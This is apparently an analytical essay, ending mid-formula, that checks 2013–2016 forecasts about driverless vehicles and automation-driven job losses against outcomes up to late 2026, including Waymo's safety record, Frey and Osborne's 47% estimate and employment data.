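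The best explanation for the delay appeared in October 2016, the same year that Foxx and Ford promised cars for 2021. In a report that month, the National Science and Technology Council pointed out that nobody can write a concise description of what driving involves. A driver has to steer, avoid obstacles, cope with a flat tyre and know when to break a rule. The Council's example of rule-breaking was a skilled driver who crosses a double yellow line to avoid an accident or get past a double-parked car.

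Each such situation is rare, but there are many of them, and people drive better than their reputation suggests. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car may meet 100 kinds of odd situation, each arising once in a million miles. In 100 million miles, the car will meet 10,000 of these situations. To match human drivers, it can make a fatal mistake in only one of them, even if it never makes one in ordinary traffic. A demonstration drive of a few hundred miles, however smooth, provides almost no evidence that a car is this reliable.

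A system that learns from examples is more reliable when its training data contain something similar to the situation it faces, and the Council warned that collecting enough rare cases would be hard. Two accidents illustrate the problem. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver wasn't watching the road. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then pulled over to the side of the road, which is normally sensible after a collision, and dragged her about six metres because she was underneath it.

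Roadworks are now causing similar trouble. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the Highway 101 site. It then suspended freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was its second freeway halt in California in a year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

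### Proof of safety

Even a car that handles rare situations well must drive a very long way before anyone can be sure of it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out the distance in 2016. They took the human death rate as $\lambda$ = 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car that is only as safe as people will drive $n$ miles without a death with probability $e^{-\lambda n}$. For a clean record to be convincing, that probability should be small, say 5%:

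$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover enough miles to demonstrate their safety. Anyone who did this calculation in 2016 had good reason to doubt that a large, well-tested service would be running by 2021.

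Waymo passed 300 million driverless miles in October 2026, as Fraga reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). That distance alone doesn't prove that its cars are as safe as human drivers. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, and a count of deaths doesn't show who was at fault. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so the miles weren't all driven by the same system. It has chosen where to drive, while the national average death rate includes driving on country roads and in icy weather.

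Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide better evidence sooner. Over its first 127 million miles, to September 2025, Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) describes newer company figures in which that advantage persists as the service grows. Waymo makes these comparisons itself, and choosing a fair human baseline is difficult, but a gap that large would remain after considerable adjustment. The Californian data count any contact, however minor, as a collision. Collisions there fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters, although the cars drove 18% further.

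According to the Council, experts agreed in 2016 that automated vehicles would eventually be safer than human drivers. They appear to have been right about city streets, at least for this one company. The Council also hoped that the technology might someday prevent most road deaths, but that would require far more automated vehicles.

### Cost and regulation

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses. According to Hong, Waymo and these businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. A driverless taxi saves a driver's pay, but the operator has to buy sensors and computers, clean and charge the cars, pay remote staff and cover the cost of miles driven without passengers. Ford and General Motors gave up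 before the savings exceeded the costs.

Regulation probably explains less of the delay than the companies' complaints suggest. Arizona welcomed driverless cars with few restrictions, yet Waymo did not open a service to the public there until late 2020, and then only in one set of suburbs. Rules mattered more in Britain, where driverless cars had no clear legal basis in 2021, and in California after the Cruise accident, when the state suspended the company's permits.

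Driverless vehicles might have arrived sooner under better rules. The Council complained in 2016 that the car industry had no system like aviation's for sharing incident data. Without reports of near misses, each company had to drive more miles to show that its cars were safe. In 2021, federal regulators began requiring developers of automated vehicles to report crashes, but most near misses still go unreported.

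### Truck driving

Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when AI could do the whole job of a truck driver. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance by 2027, with little of the usual disagreement. Respondents with first degrees from North America and those with first degrees from Asia differed from each other by less than half a year, compared with 44 years for human-level AI. AI Impacts reports a 50% chance within ten years both from respondents who were asked for a number of years and from those who were asked for a probability. For 20 years, the chance was 90% in the first group and 75% in the second.

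Those ten years ended in mid-2026. The survey asked about feasibility, so the forecast could be right even if companies still used human drivers. Even so, the public evidence doesn't show that it was. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Its trucks followed fixed motorway routes between depots, whereas human truck drivers also back into cramped loading bays, secure loads and drive through snowstorms.

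Neither the 2027 forecast nor the forecast of a 90% chance by 2036 can be judged yet. The 90% forecast will be a much stronger test than one that gives an even chance.

Trucks have been harder to automate than their simple routes suggest. A loaded truck at 65 miles an hour needs about 160 metres to stop, so its sensors must recognise hazards from further away than those of a taxi in town. Some rules were also written for trucks with drivers. American law requires the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles. Regulators rejected Aurora's request for an exemption in 2024 but granted a temporary one in 2025.

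### The threatened driving jobs

The White House's economists estimated in December 2016 that automated vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing US jobs. The Executive Office of the President published the working. The economists listed occupations that consist mainly of driving, then gave each a range of weights for the share of its jobs at risk, based on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology. Heavy trucks had 1,678,280 drivers and weights of 0.80 to 1.0:

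$$1{,}678{,}280 \times 0.80 \approx 1{,}342{,}620 \qquad 1{,}678{,}280 \times 1.0 = 1{,}678{,}280$$

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 (thousands, rounded) | Share at risk (weight) | Threatened or altered (thousands, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678 | 80–100% | 1,343–1,678 |
| Light-truck and delivery drivers | 827 | 20–60% | 165–496 |
| School and special bus drivers | 506 | 30–40% | 152–202 |
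| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364 | 90–100% | 328–364 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181 | 60–100% | 109–181 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 169 | 60–100% | 101–169 |
| Total | 3,724 | | 2,197–3,090 |

Heavy trucks account for more than half the total, so the estimate depends mostly on one pair of weights, which look too high. The economists lowered the weights for school buses because somebody must look after the children, and delivery vans have low weights too. Heavy-truck drivers also do work besides driving, and the economists note in their own table that these drivers may have to unload. If heavy trucks had the same weights as delivery vans, the total would be 1.2 to 2.4 million.

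The estimate leaves out new jobs, counts jobs that would change rather than disappear, and has no date, so it is not a forecast of job losses. The economists warned that the changes might take "years or decades" because adoption lags behind what is technically possible, and that warning has held up better than the car companies' predictions from that time.

So far the main driving occupations have grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just over 2 million heavy-truck drivers and about a million light-truck drivers in May 2024, each roughly a fifth more than in 2015. The Bureau has since redrawn its categories for taxi and bus drivers, so those figures are hard to compare. Ride-hailing has expanded greatly, and press reports in 2025 put the number of drivers in California alone at about 800,000, many of them part-time. Grace and colleagues wrote that self-driving technology "might replace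 millions of driving jobs over the coming decade". It didn't replace jobs on that scale, although employment might have grown faster without it.

The direct effect of driverless taxis on drivers' work must still be small. If a ride-hailing driver completes 20 trips in a full shift, Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California equal about 2,500 shifts a day. That is enough for drivers in San Francisco to notice but too few to show up in national statistics.

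### Drivers and housecleaners

The same December report compared two low-paid jobs and predicted that, in the near to medium term, drivers would "probably be impacted more by automation than will housecleaners." Both jobs require a machine to find its way through complicated surroundings. But the economists reasoned that a driver has a definite destination and a set of rules, while "clean the house" is a much looser instruction.

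The economists were right that driving would be automated before cleaning. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers every day, while household robots still can't do a cleaner's job. Their prediction was safer than most, since they named no year and said only "probably". Neither occupation has yet lost many jobs to machines. The reason they gave has also held up well, as Waymo's cars still have most trouble when they must follow instructions looser than the rules of the road, such as a police officer's signal or a row of cones.

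## Did automation remove as many jobs as forecast?

Driving jobs have grown since 2016, and total American payrolls rose by nearly 14 million between December 2016 and November 2026, when the unemployment rate was 4%. The mass unemployment that many people feared has not happened. But the growth in total employment doesn't measure how many jobs machines removed, and the most famous number in the debate, Frey and Osborne's 47%, was an estimate of what machines might be able to do.

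### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated which American occupations computers and robots could take over. They matched O\*NET, a US government database of the skills and tasks in each occupation, to employment figures. This gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, about 97% of the total. A journal published the paper in 2017, when policymakers had already been quoting it for years.

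There was no data on how automatable each occupation was, so Frey and Osborne relied on judgement. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations they felt confident about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

To extend its labels to the other 632 occupations, "The Future of Employment" identifies three kinds of work that machines were bad at, which are handling objects in untidy surroundings, thinking creatively and dealing with people. It measures these with nine O\*NET scores, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. The manual dexterity scale, for example, runs from screwing in a light bulb to performing open-heart surgery.

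A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier then learned how the nine scores were related to the 70 labels. For an occupation with scores $x$, it works out an "automatability" value $f(x)$ and converts that into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

A value of 0 gives 50%, and a value of about 0.85 gives 70%. The program assumes that occupations with similar scores have similar values. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, its estimate moves towards 50%.

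Frey and Osborne tested the program a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation that the group had labelled automatable and one that it hadn't, the program ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the group's judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were accurate. If the group was wrong about what machines could do, the program would repeat the mistake across all 702 occupations.

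Finally, Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 70% and low risk if it was below 30%. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of US employment, medium-risk ones for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%.

The probabilities are easy to misread. Bookkeeping clerks got 98%, which is roughly the program's confidence that bookkeeping belongs with the occupations that the group labelled automatable. No date enters the calculation. Nor is 47% the share of jobs that the model expects to be automatable, because the cut-off counts every job in an occupation at 71% and none in an occupation at 69%. The expected share is the average probability across all jobs. The three groups alone put its lowest possible value at

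$$0.47 \times 0.7 + 0.19 \times 0.3 + 0.33 \times 0 \approx 0.39$$

and its highest at

$$0.47 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 0.7 + 0.33 \times 0.3 \approx 0.70$$

### How a task-based method reached 9%

The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they used an international survey in which workers reported how often they did tasks such as writing reports, teaching others or trying to persuade people. About three quarters of bookkeeping clerks, for example, worked in a group or dealt with people face to face.

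Arntz and her colleagues relied on Frey and Osborne's judgements about what machines could do. They gave each American worker in the survey Frey and Osborne's probability for that worker's occupation. They then estimated how the probabilities varied with workers' tasks and some other characteristics, and used that relationship to calculate a new probability for each person. With the same 70% cut-off, only 9% of American workers were at high risk. The average across 21 rich countries was also 9%.

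The large drop has two causes. One is that many people in "automatable" occupations spend part of their time on tasks that were hard to automate in 2016. The other is statistical. When a model explains only part of the variation in a set of numbers, its predictions bunch towards the average, so fewer of them exceed a high cut-off, even if the original numbers were right. Frey and Osborne also objected to the model's use of personal characteristics such as education, which don't affect whether, for example, a self-driving taxi can replace a driver.

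A later OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) used more detailed occupational data and put 14% of jobs across 32 countries at high risk. All three studies depend on the same 70 labels from Oxford, and their estimates range from 9% to 47% mostly because they generalise from those labels differently. We therefore can't learn much about whether the labels were right by comparing the estimates.

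### How an estimate became a forecast

White House economists combined the two results in December 2016, when the Executive Office of the President wrote that estimates of "the scale of threatened jobs over the next decade or two" ranged from 9% to 47%. It treated the loss of those jobs as hypothetical, but it also said that Frey and Osborne had asked experts what AI could feasibly replace over roughly the next decade or two. In fact, the experts had answered a yes-or-no question about the equipment available at the time.

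In the same report, the economists also presented median probabilities as shares of jobs. They wrote that 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying more than $40, but the axis of the accompanying chart labels these figures as median probabilities. If the middle job in a group has an 83% probability, the share of jobs above the 70% cut-off could be anywhere from half to all.

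In November 2015 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, applied a version of the Oxford method to British jobs and said that up to 15 million, about half the total, could be at risk. Newspapers reported this as the number of jobs that robots might take.

Frey and Osborne replied in 2018 that people had misread their work. They said they had estimated how susceptible existing jobs were to new technology, not how quickly employers would automate them. Their paper supports this. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote, and they explained that the number might be lower because employers may not buy machines while labour is cheap, and regulators or the public may resist. One of their examples was a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records, which the British government scrapped in 2011 after doctors objected. They also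 did not try to count the jobs that new technology would create.

Other passages in the paper do read like forecasts. In the introduction, Frey and Osborne argue that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". Later, they suggest reading their probabilities as "a rough timeline", in which high-risk occupations are likely to be replaced "relatively soon". They describe a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, followed by a slowdown while engineers work on the harder problems. In the conclusion, they expect the jobs at risk could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

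Frey and Osborne are right that their 47% figure never measured job losses. Their reply is less convincing about the paper as a whole, because readers correctly understood its passages on truck drivers and office clerks to mean that most of them would soon be replaced. If the deadline is "a decade or two", the claim that machines will be technically able to do the jobs it counted could still come true by 2033. That claim is hard to meet, because an occupation counts only if machines can do all of its work.

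### Employment and productivity since 2016

The US had about 13.8 million more payroll jobs in November 2026 than in December 2016, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 145.4 million. The Bureau's preliminary count for October 2026 was 159.3 million. In early December it cut its September and October figures by 78,000 jobs and reported a loss of 6,000 for November, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), which brings the total to about 159.2 million.

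The unemployment rate was 4.7% at the end of 2016. It fell to 4% in November 2026, as Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports. The share of people aged 16 and over who have jobs slipped from 59.7% in late 2016 to 59.3% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). An ageing population could easily explain a change of that size.

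Employment also rose in other rich countries. Britain had about 31 million people in work when Haldane's estimate of 15 million jobs at risk was in the news, and about 34 million in late 2025. Unemployment was a little over 5% both times. In Japan, employment rose from about 65 million in 2016 to 68 million in 2025, while the population fell by about four million. More women and older people had taken jobs.

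Productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, is a useful second measure because it rises when machines replace workers and output stays the same. American productivity growth was weak before the forecasts, at 1.0% a year in the decade after 2005. The White House economists thought it plausible that growth would pick up, and it did. Productivity grew 2.1% a year from late 2019 to the middle of 2026, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That is an improvement, but 2.1% is also the average since 1947. Productivity also grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

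A rough calculation shows how far this is from the most alarming reading of the 47%. Suppose machines took over 47% of all work within ten years, nobody found new work, and the country produced as much as before. Output per hour would have to grow by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-0.47}\right)^{1/10} - 1 \approx 6.6\%$$

a year, or by 3.2% a year if the change took twenty years. At the actual rate of 2.1%, the same output needs about 19% less labour after a decade, and that saving comes from every kind of improvement, including better management and education. The calculation isn't a strict limit on automation, because people who lose jobs to machines may move into work with lower output per hour, which pulls the average down. Still, it would be strange for machines to have replaced nearly half of all work with so little effect on productivity.

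### Why total employment can't show how many jobs AI removed

Employment changes by the number of jobs created minus the number that disappear, and jobs disappear for many reasons:

$$\Delta E = \text{created} - \text{removed by AI} - \text{removed by everything else}$$

We can't calculate any of the three terms on the right just from knowing that $\Delta E$ was 13.8 million. AI could have removed ten thousand jobs or five million, with other hiring making up the difference. Farming is the standard historical example of this. Almost half of American workers were in agriculture in 1870 and fewer than 2% are now, largely because of machinery, yet total employment grew greatly over that time.

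Ordinary job turnover is also much larger than any of the forecast losses. According to the Executive Office of the President, shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6% of American jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. Losing 47% of jobs over ten years would average about 1.2% every three months, a fifth of the normal rate. Losing 9% would average about 0.2%, which would be too small to detect in the total.

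That comparison understates the harm from automation. A waiter whose restaurant closes can usually look for the same job elsewhere, but a worker whose occupation is disappearing can't. The White House economists cited research on people who lost their jobs when a plant closed or a company moved, which found that ten or more years later they still earned at least 10% less than before. Total employment can recover completely while many of the people who lost jobs do not, and it can rise while particular occupations or young workers do badly.

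Other events can also outweigh technology's effect on employment. The pandemic removed 21.9 million American payroll jobs between February and April 2020, and payrolls did not recover until June 2022. In 2025, when chatbots were spreading quickly through offices, payrolls grew by only about 116,000. But the federal government was also cutting staff that year, and a sharp fall in immigration left fewer new workers to hire, so the slow growth is not clear evidence that AI was removing jobs.

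November 2026 is an even clearer example of how headline figures can mislead. Employers cut jobs that month, yet the unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank by 178,000. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. That would have looked alarming in a year of high immigration, but Baker said most estimates suggest it is enough to stop unemployment from rising with net immigration close to zero.

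Measuring how many jobs AI removed requires an estimate of how many there would have been without it. Frey and Osborne described the ideal experiment as two identical economies, cut off from the rest of the world, with the new technology arriving in only one. The closest available substitute is to compare places or firms that adopted a technology at different rates. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, made this comparison for industrial robots. It found that local areas whose industries took up more robots between 1990 and 2007 had weaker growth in employment and wages, and estimated that robots had reduced US employment by about 400,000 jobs. This loss isn't visible in total employment, which rose by tens of millions over the same period.

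### Forecasts with numbers and dates

A few forecasters did give job numbers or dates. In 2014, Pew Research Center asked a non-random group of technology experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 who answered, 52% said no and 48% said yes. Many of those who said yes expected serious harm to both factory and office workers. Nobody has counted the jobs that machines displaced and created, but the 52% look right, because the US had nearly 20 million more payroll jobs at the end of 2025 than when Pew published the answers.

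In September 2016 the research company Forrester forecast that robots, including software such as chatbots, would eliminate 6% of US jobs, or about 8.7 million, by 2021. Payroll totals are a poor test of this forecast because their changes mostly reflect the pandemic and the recovery. Compared with September 2016, there were 2.1 million fewer jobs in January 2021 and 4.8 million more in December 2021. The forecast still looks much too high, because it required more than twenty times the job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found, in less than a third of the time. Their estimate covers only industrial robots, but there is no sign that the software of 2016–2021 made up the difference.

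*The Future of Jobs* (2016), a World Economic Forum report based on a survey of large employers, forecast that 15 major economies would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million between 2015 and 2020, for a net loss of 5.1 million. Newspapers treated this as a forecast about robots, although it also covered causes such as ageing and political instability. The net loss was less than 0.3% of the roughly 1.86 billion workers in those economies. There is no way to score the forecast, because such a small change would have been hard to detect in a normal year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that the pandemic left 114 million fewer people in work worldwide in 2020 than in 2019.

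The Forum's 2018 edition is more useful because its forecast can be checked against later editions. Employers said machines did 29% of work hours in their industries in 2018, and they expected 42% by 2022 and 52% by 2025. In the 2023 edition, employers put the share at 34%, a rise of 5 percentage points instead of the 13 expected by 2022.

The forecast for 2025 is harder to check because the Forum had changed the question to allow for people and machines working together. Employers then said that technology alone did 22% of tasks, people alone did 47%, and the two together did 30%. The forecast of 52% comes true only if we count all the shared work as machine work, which isn't what employers had been asked in 2018. These "actual" shares are also employers' impressions, and each edition surveyed different companies. The same 2018 report suggested that the change could displace 75 million jobs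 and create 133 million by 2022, but nobody has produced a matching count.

In 2017, consultants at the McKinsey Global Institute wrote that automation could displace between almost none and 30% of the hours worked worldwide by 2030, with a midpoint of 15%. That date hasn't arrived, and the range is so wide that it is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove it wrong.

Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's first Treasury Secretary, offered the boldest reassurance. In March 2017, three months after the Obama administration had written about AI's effect on jobs over the next decade or two, he told Axios that AI taking American jobs was 50 to 100 years away, too far off to be on his radar. Later that year he explained that he had been thinking of robots like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, and agreed that self-driving cars would arrive soon and that workers needed to prepare.

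Taken literally, Mnuchin's original remark was wrong within nine years. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that American employers gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 announced job cuts in 2025. Some of them may have attributed ordinary cost-cutting to AI, but the software company Salesforce said AI agents had allowed it to reduce its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. If Mnuchin meant that AI wouldn't put large numbers of Americans out of work for 50 years, he has been right so far, though the forecast period has four decades left.

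| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of US jobs could be automated | Perhaps 2023–2033 | Machines can fully do few occupations | Open; not a forecast of losses |
| Executive Office of the President: 9–47% of US jobs threatened | 2026–2036 | 13.8 million more payroll jobs | Too vague, since "threatened" is undefined |
| Pew: 52% of experts expect no net displacement | 2025 | Employment grew strongly | Probably right |
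| Forrester: robots eliminate 6% of US jobs | 2021 | No evidence of losses on that scale | Probably far too high |
| World Economic Forum: net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies | 2020 | Hidden by the pandemic | Can't be scored |
| World Economic Forum: machines do 42% of work hours | 2022 | 34%, by employers' estimates | Too high |
| World Economic Forum: machines do 52% of work hours | 2025 | 22% alone, 30% shared with people | Too high, unless all shared work counts |
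| McKinsey: automation displaces 0–30% of work hours | 2030 | Not yet due | Open, and very hard to miss |
| Mnuchin: AI job losses 50–100 years away | 2067–2117 | Some employers have replaced staff with AI | Wrong as stated; open if he meant mass unemployment |

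## Did the forecasts pick out the right jobs?

Even if Frey and Osborne's 47% was far too high, their scores could still have ranked occupations correctly. The ranking matters more than the total to someone choosing a career or a government deciding whom to retrain. Forecasters in 2013–2016 mostly thought that low-paid, routine work was at greatest risk and that creative and professional work was fairly safe. The jobs they thought riskiest did grow more slowly in the following years, though the connection was weak. Language models later proved most useful for tasks such as writing and translating, which the forecasters had rated as much safer than roofing or washing dishes.

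### The forecast

In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President used Frey and Osborne's results to compare automation risk across wage levels. As expected, lower-paid jobs had higher risk. The median was 83% for jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% for those paying $20 to $40 and 4% for those paying more than $40.

The pattern by education was similar. Using a task-based method, Arntz and her colleagues estimated that 44% of American workers who hadn't finished high school had highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. The White House economists therefore expected automation to keep pushing down demand and wages for less-educated workers.

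The economists also forecast which jobs would do well. Robots were clumsy and AI had little ability to create anything, so they thought that work requiring manual dexterity, creativity, social skill or general knowledge would probably thrive.

### The three bottlenecks

These expectations resemble Frey and Osborne's list of "bottlenecks", the kinds of work that machines were bad at. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, set out the job characteristics that stood for each one:

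| Bottleneck | Characteristics in the model |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped spaces and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Robots in 2013 had trouble finding and gripping oddly shaped objects in a cluttered room, and often couldn't recover after dropping something. Creative work was hard to automate because nobody could write down rules for what makes a story or a joke good. To do work that relied on social skills, a machine would have had to recognise people's emotions and respond to them at once.

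The dexterity bottleneck did almost nothing to lower the risk scores. Coelli and Borland found no clear relationship between the three manipulation measures and the labels that Frey and Osborne's group had given its 70 occupations. Across all the occupations, jobs that needed more dexterity got *higher* risk scores, with roofers, for example, at 90%. The pattern probably arose because dexterous jobs tend to need less originality and persuasion, and the program had learned to give low scores mainly to jobs that needed those skills.

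The White House forecast was inconsistent because it predicted that dexterity would protect workers, but based its wage bands on scores in which dexterity was associated with greater risk. Many low-paid jobs are manual, so this error would have made low-paid work look more vulnerable than the economists' reasoning implied.

Coelli and Borland also doubted some of the original labels. The group had classed accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their listed tasks include interviewing staff and designing accounting systems. It had also assumed that plenty of data would be available, even though collecting information is a large part of many professional jobs.

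### Did the riskier jobs grow more slowly?

Frey and Osborne didn't predict employment, so it would be unfair to expect their scores to match it closely. But if technology has much effect on jobs and the scores rank occupations well, riskier occupations should grow more slowly than safer ones.

Coelli and Borland tested this on 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% and the others by 10.9%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that riskier occupations grew more slowly was stronger when they used the full range of probabilities instead of the 70% cut-off, but the probabilities still explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth. One high-risk occupation, personal care aides, grew from 1.14 million workers to more than 2 million.

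They then added a classification that economists had used since 2003, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly manual or mental. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by only about 1%, while the other three types grew by 11% or 12%. Once the model included these categories, Frey and Osborne's scores added almost no predictive power. Much of their apparent success came from identifying office and sales jobs, which economists already knew were in trouble.

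The gap was larger in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and uses the OECD's own task-based risk estimates. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of 38 occupational groups and by 18% in the safer half. These are simple averages, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Clerical support workers and printing workers were among the few groups that shrank, but food preparation assistants, the riskiest group, had the second-fastest growth.

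*Oops*, a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours automation, reports a correlation of only 0.26 between Frey and Osborne's risk scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The number of insurance underwriters, who were at the top of the risk list, grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, who were at the bottom, fell by 8.9%.

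The most recent test is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. From 2019 to 2024, employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in medium-risk ones, and grew by 8% in low-risk ones. But the paper covers only 70 occupations, chosen because AI chatbots were either especially useful or especially useless for them, and its averages are not weighted by the size of each occupation. The number of fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne had given a 98% risk, rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group's average fall would be about 6%, the same as the medium-risk group's.

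In a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel looked at the growth from 2008 to 2018 of 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples. Earlier computers had hardly affected ten of them, including interpreters, cleaners and fast-food workers. Together these ten grew by 13.9%, about twice as fast as all jobs. The other seventeen, which websites, office software or offshoring had already affected, grew by only 2.7%.

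The steepest falls in Handel's list are also poor evidence for the effects of AI. The number of telemarketers halved, but the Bureau's researchers attributed this mainly to caller ID and "do not call" lists. The number of computer programmers fell by 41%, which the researchers attributed mostly to offshoring. Software developers, a separate and larger category, grew quickly. The period Handel studied began before most of the automation forecasts and ended before language models were in wide use, so his results provide little evidence about AI in the 2020s.

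The Bureau also publishes its own ten-year employment projections, which rely heavily on past trends and take account of a technology only once employers are adopting it. Handel reports in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work* that these projections predicted eight-year changes in the size of the three risk groups better than Frey and Osborne's scores did. He worked for the Bureau, and Frey and Osborne had said they weren't forecasting the mix of occupations, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, it suggests that a planner in 2013 would have done better to use the Bureau's projections. The Bureau's latest projections show office support jobs falling by 3.9% and sales jobs by 2% between 2024 and 2034.

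### How a weak correlation can go with a real gap

In the OECD's figures, the safer jobs grew three times as fast as the riskier ones, which suggests the forecast was successful, while a correlation of 0.26 suggests it was poor. The two results are compatible because the gap between two averages doesn't show how much the occupations within each group differ.

Suppose that half of all occupations are risky and grow by 6% on average, while the other half are safe and grow by 18%. Suppose also that growth within each half varies with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, an invented but reasonable figure. The size of the correlation between risk and growth is then

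$$r = \frac{12/2}{\sqrt{(12/2)^2 + 22^2}} \approx 0.26$$

Squaring this correlation gives about 0.07, so whether an occupation is risky explains only about 7% of the variation in growth. If growth rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen risky occupation will outgrow a randomly chosen safe one about 35% of the time.

A government planning training for hundreds of occupations might find odds like these somewhat useful. They are much less useful to someone deciding whether to become an insurance underwriter, because ageing populations, trade, fashion or the pandemic can affect a single occupation more than automation does.

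### Low pay and low-paid jobs

The White House forecast of pressure on low wages has held up less well than the ranking of jobs. Broady and colleagues found that average pay from 2019 to 2024 rose by 26% in high-risk occupations and 22% in low-risk ones. They warn that this could partly reflect which workers remained after the job losses, and an extraordinary rise in pay for people working as models also lifted the high-risk average. But the economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in 2023 that the lowest-paid American workers had made unusually large gains after the pandemic, as employers competed for staff. Those gains reversed a substantial part of the growth in wage inequality since 1980.

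Employment among less-educated workers also held up better than the risk scores implied. In 2012, 74% of them worked in the riskier half of the OECD's occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The less-educated group's employment rate still kept pace with everyone else's until 2019, largely because the number of people with little education was falling along with demand for their labour. But those who remained became more concentrated in risky jobs.

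### How language models changed the ranking

Researchers can now measure which jobs AI is useful for by looking at what people do with it. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, such as responding to customers or programming computers. They then gave each occupation $i$ an AI exposure score, which they call "AI applicability":

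$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

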